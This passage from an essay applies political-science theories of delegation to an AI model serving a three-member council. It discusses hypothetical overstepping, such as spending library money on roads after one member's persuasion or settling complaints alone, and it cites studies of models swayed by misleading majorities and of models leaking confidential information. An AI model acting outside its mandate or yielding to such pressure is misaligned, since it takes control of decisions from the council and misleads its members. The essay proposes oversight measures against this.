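It could also decide in advance that the assistant must undo any action outside its mandate. Restoring L would then not require another vote, so Chloe's support would be unnecessary. This would work for a room booking or an unsent letter, but not for money that a contractor has already spent.

### A disobedient agent and a new majority

An agent's actions can move away from the original decision for two reasons. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, calls it bureaucratic drift when an agency departs from what the enacting coalition wanted, and legislative drift when later legislators with different preferences undo the original agreement. Other political scientists call the latter coalitional drift.

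Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in 1989 that close control lets a legislature correct an agency easily, but also lets the next legislature redirect it toward what may be different goals. An independent agency is harder for a new majority to redirect, but also harder for its creators to correct. Gersen cites evidence that US state legislators use more insulated boards when they are less certain of their political future.

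*A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath, 2019) studies how lawmakers limit both risks when one party controls Congress and the presidency. A partial solution is a statutory deadline, which can make an agency write its rules while the party that gave it the power is still in office.

For the council's assistant, the two kinds of drift call for opposite responses. If the assistant spends library money on roads because Ben has persuaded it, the council should correct it. If an election replaces Ana and the new council validly votes for roads, the assistant should obey. Ana and Chloe might want to program it to resist that change, but then they would be using it to govern after losing their majority.

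### Notice before acting

A council can restrict its assistant in advance or check its work afterwards. According to Gersen, legislatures tend to substitute one for the other. For example, state legislatures that can veto agency rules seem to write less detailed statutes. Advance restrictions can waste an agent's expertise, but a body without that expertise may struggle to judge the agent's work afterwards.

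| Remedy in legislatures | Form for an AI assistant | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures fixed in advance | Notice to every member before it acts | Delay |
| Complaints from people affected | A log open to all members, with a way to object | Time spent reading entries and judging complaints |
| Expiry dates | Mandates that lapse unless the council renews them | Repeated votes and a risk of gaps |
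| Rules for reopening decisions | A waiting period before another vote | Bad decisions last longer |

McCubbins and colleagues favor procedures fixed in advance. Under formal rulemaking, a US agency must announce that it is considering a change, invite comments, hold a hearing and publish evidence for its decision. This gives politicians time to act before the agency creates a new status quo and a new coalition forms to defend it. Politicians can also agree to block all departures from a law before any of them knows which departure would suit them.

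The effect of an assistant's notice depends on what happens if nobody responds. Suppose the council has adopted L and the assistant gives a week's notice that it will carry out T instead. If silence counts as consent, Ana can't stop the change alone, and Ben and Chloe have no reason to help her. If the assistant must drop the plan unless the council approves it, Ben and Chloe have to pass a resolution. If they succeed, the council will have changed its decision by its own procedure.

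Requiring notice also causes delay, which is a serious drawback when the assistant could otherwise finish a task in minutes. The council could require a week's notice for a contract, an hour's notice for a public letter and no notice for a correction to the minutes.

McCubbins and colleagues also claim that procedures can "stack the deck" by giving favored groups more influence over an agency, but the evidence for this is weaker. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, studied the public comments on a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors. The agency was more responsive to doctors who expected lower fees than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Gersen concludes that procedures affect policy but don't always let a legislature control it. Notice is therefore a good way to give the council time, but not a reliable way to control what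 the assistant does.

### Complaints and an open log

Legislators rarely have time to watch an agency closely. In 1984, Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared routine inspections to police patrols and complaints from the people a policy affects to "fire alarms". Relying on fire alarms is less work for legislators because somebody else does the watching.

The assistant could support both methods by keeping a log that all three members can read. Each entry would record what the assistant did, which resolution authorized the action and who asked for it. A librarian or builder who noticed a mistake could object, and the members could check the complaint against the log. They could also use a single vote to reverse every unauthorized action since the last meeting. Congress does something similar when it adds bans on particular agency actions to a large spending bill. Each member may like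 some of the actions, but all the members may still gain from stopping all of the actions together.

Complaints are an incomplete safeguard. Gersen notes that an agency may collude with the groups that would otherwise raise the alarm. Taking a complaint to court can also move policy away from what the legislature chose. *Structural reform litigation* models lawsuits that interest groups bring against agencies on behalf of the people the agencies serve. Because courts let the two sides negotiate a remedy, the group and the agency may agree on a different policy, even if the judge is neutral.

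The assistant should not settle complaints on its own. If residents object to a road plan, it could pause the work and tell the council, but it should not offer them a new crossing in return for dropping the complaint.

### Mandates that lapse

A law with an expiry date ends unless enough legislators vote to renew it, instead of continuing until enough vote to repeal it. Gersen (2007) shows in *Temporary Legislation* that legislatures have long used such dates. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended this limit because it would make Congress reconsider the need for an army and vote on it publicly. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued for an expiry date on a tax law because the president or a single chamber could otherwise block its repeal.

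Gerry's argument applies well to a council that needs three votes to withdraw a permission. If the assistant's permission to sign contracts has no end date, one member can keep it in place. If the permission lapses after a year and renewal takes two votes, no member can preserve it alone.

Scholars disagree about the other benefits. Gersen argues that expiry dates help legislatures learn and adjust when they face new risks, while Kysar (2011) argues that they usually don't give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt finds that expiry dates can help if they lead to real oversight and the law lapses by default, but become "symbolic deadlines" without serious review.

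An assistant could easily turn its own renewal into a formality by drafting one motion to extend forty permissions at once. The council could instead ask for a separate motion for each important permission, with a list of the times the assistant had used it. Permissions it had never used could lapse. But lapses that nobody notices are dangerous, especially if a mandate to pay wages expires between meetings.

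### Reopening a decision

Shepsle (1999), in *The political economy of state reform*, points out that the effort of reconsidering, as well as rules, can keep groups from constantly revisiting their decisions. An AI assistant that drafts quickly reduces this effort, so a group may reopen decisions it used to leave alone because nobody wanted another long meeting.

The council could adopt a rule to replace the effort that once discouraged repeat votes. For example, the assistant might refuse to schedule another vote on the same budget for three months unless all three members agree. This would protect bad decisions as well as good ones, so the rule should exempt emergencies. It should also exempt orders that only require the assistant to follow the existing budget, since otherwise a mistake in carrying out that budget could go uncorrected for three months.

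### Members who lobby separately

A member who can't persuade a colleague may try to persuade the assistant. Economists use the term common agency for situations where several principals independently try to influence one agent. Bernheim and Whinston distinguish cases where the principals choose to share an agent from cases where the agent already holds a position that affects them all. For example, manufacturers may hire the same sales agent, while a brand manager may have to answer to both marketing and finance.

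In Bernheim and Whinston's model, each principal offers the agent a payment that depends on the result, which the principals can see, but they can't see exactly what the agent did. The agent cares only about the total payment, so each principal can cancel out the others' offers and add its own. Bernheim and Whinston prove that in equilibrium the principals together pay no more than necessary for the action the agent takes.

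But the agent may take the wrong action. If the principals could get the ideal result at the ideal cost by cooperating, they can also get it by making separate offers. If they couldn't, because the agent's work is hard to observe, acting separately generally makes the result even worse. Coordination is therefore most valuable when the principals have trouble seeing what their agent does.

Councillors don't pay their assistant, but their approval could act somewhat like payment if its developers train it on users' ratings. Even without such training, lobbying the assistant wastes time. Ana, Ben and Chloe could each spend an hour a week arguing with it about the $10,000 left over from the library, and their efforts might largely cancel out. McCubbins and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why politicians might agree in advance to limit their influence over an agency. They add that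 politicians don't want the agency to choose which of them to favor, since it could use that power to extract concessions.

A shared agent also knows more than any one principal can easily ask about. When there is only one principal, economists can usually study a contract as if the agent reported its private information about the job. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023) explains that this shortcut fails with several principals because the agent also knows what the other principals have offered and what it has told them. If Ana asks the assistant only how the library project is going, she may not learn that Ben has asked it to choose a cheaper roof. The log should therefore include members' requests about how to carry out a resolution, even those the assistant refused.

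### Majorities, long messages and confident experts

The number and style of messages can sway a model even if nobody rewards it. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one AI model answer questions after reading answers and reasons from five others. They told some of the five to argue for a wrong answer. All the questions had correct answers, and they covered academic subjects, social stereotypes and the choice of software tools.

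Most models coped with one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy collapsed when three of the five were misleading. When all five were misleading, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10%. When all five were honest, accuracy generally stayed the same or improved slightly, so reading other opinions didn't in itself lower accuracy.

Longer arguments lowered accuracy more, even with a single misleading adviser. On the questions about stereotypes, Qwen2.5 7B lost three to four percentage points as the wrong argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about ten points when the question contained enough information to answer it, but was barely affected when the right answer was that nobody could tell. More capable advisers were also more persuasive. Appeals to expertise or logic lowered the larger Qwen model's accuracy on academic questions but had little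 extra effect on the smaller one.

This study used AI models as advisers and tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it doesn't show how strongly a current assistant would react to three councillors. The choice between a library and roads also has no correct answer, and the assistant should follow the majority after a valid vote.

The danger is greater when the assistant summarizes facts before a vote. Suppose Ben and Chloe both write that the builder's bid has expired, while Ana correctly writes that it hasn't. The assistant should check the bid, no matter how many members disagree with Ana. The council could also use ordinary software to count the votes, and it could ask each member for a statement of the same length. Ko and colleagues didn't test these precautions, but the precautions would remove two of the cues that misled the models.

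### A company's lawyer and a legislature's drafters

Lawyers already have rules for serving a client made up of people who disagree. Under Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a company's lawyer represents the organization, which acts through its authorized officers and directors. The lawyer normally has to accept their decisions, even unwise ones. But if an officer is breaking the law or a duty to the company in a way likely to harm it seriously, the lawyer must usually tell someone higher up, and if necessary the board. When the company's interests conflict with those of someone who works for it, the lawyer must explain to that person that the company is the client.

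The US House of Representatives has an Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft bills for members of both parties. Federal law requires the office to be impartial about policy and to keep an attorney-client relationship with each member and committee it advises. Two members on opposite sides of an issue can both ask for help without either learning the other's plans.

In *Legislative Methodology*, Rubin reports David Marcello's observation that advice on drafting laws treats the drafter as a "value-neutral technician" who turns a client's instructions into legal language. An assistant with agenda power doesn't fit that description.

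The two models conflict when one member's private request affects another's vote. Suppose Chloe asks the assistant to draft a tax cut for her to propose at the next meeting, and Ana then asks whether the library budget is safe. An assistant that works like legislative counsel must keep Chloe's plan secret, but if it works like a company's lawyer, its client is the council as a whole, so Chloe can't count on it to keep her plan from the other two members.

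The council could use both models by separating drafting from carrying out decisions. Members' drafts and voting plans would be private, while everything the assistant did in the council's name would go in the open log. If Ana asked whether Chloe had made a request, the assistant would say that it doesn't discuss members' drafts, whether or not Chloe had made one. It could still tell Ana that T would beat L if all three voted according to their known rankings, as long as it would tell the others too.

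Facts about the council's own business need a different rule. The assistant should warn each member before a private session that it will share information about the council's money, contracts and legal duties. Then, if Chloe mentions while drafting in private that the builder has gone bankrupt, the assistant can tell Ana before she votes. Private sessions should also run separately, with no shared memory, because some models in Yang and colleagues' tests leaked confidential information during long conversations.

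### Assistants in parliaments and boardrooms

Existing systems serve different people. In August 2025, the British member of parliament Mark Sewards introduced an AI version of himself to answer constituents' questions, so that system serves one member. In October 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that all 83 members of parliament from his Socialist Party would get AI assistants to record debates and suggest responses. Those assistants would serve only one of the parties in parliament.

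Other parliamentary systems mainly serve the institution. Noveck, in *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, testimony to a US House subcommittee in December 2025, describes several of them:

| System | What it does | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Question-sorting tools in Brazil's Senate | Group the public's questions for hearings | Senate staff, who pass questions to the committee chair |
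| Ulysses, Brazil | Analyzes bills and flags conflicting amendments | Legislative staff |
| CAMINAR, Chile | Compares proposals and checks them against the constitution | The legislature |
| Archibot, European Parliament | Answers questions about legislative history | Parliament's staff and the public |

Brazil's Senate received 69,000 questions for 440 hearings in 2024, and senators responded to about 90% of them. AI tools help staff sort the questions, but the committee chair decides which ones to use and so controls the agenda. Noveck proposes a trial in the US House in which staff would give the sorted questions to the chair, the senior member of the minority party and the other members. This would make it harder for the chair to ignore an awkward question unnoticed.

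Some companies have gone further and given AI systems a seat on the board. In 2024, International Holding Company, a conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, made an AI system called Aiden Insight a board observer. Because it has no vote, it can advise the whole board while remaining the board's agent. In October 2025, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member.

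Giving an AI system a vote makes it part of the collective principal. If the council gave its assistant a fourth vote, a majority would be three. Only two members prefer L to last year's budget, and the same is true of R and T, so the assistant could decide which of the three passed. Only M could pass without the assistant's vote.
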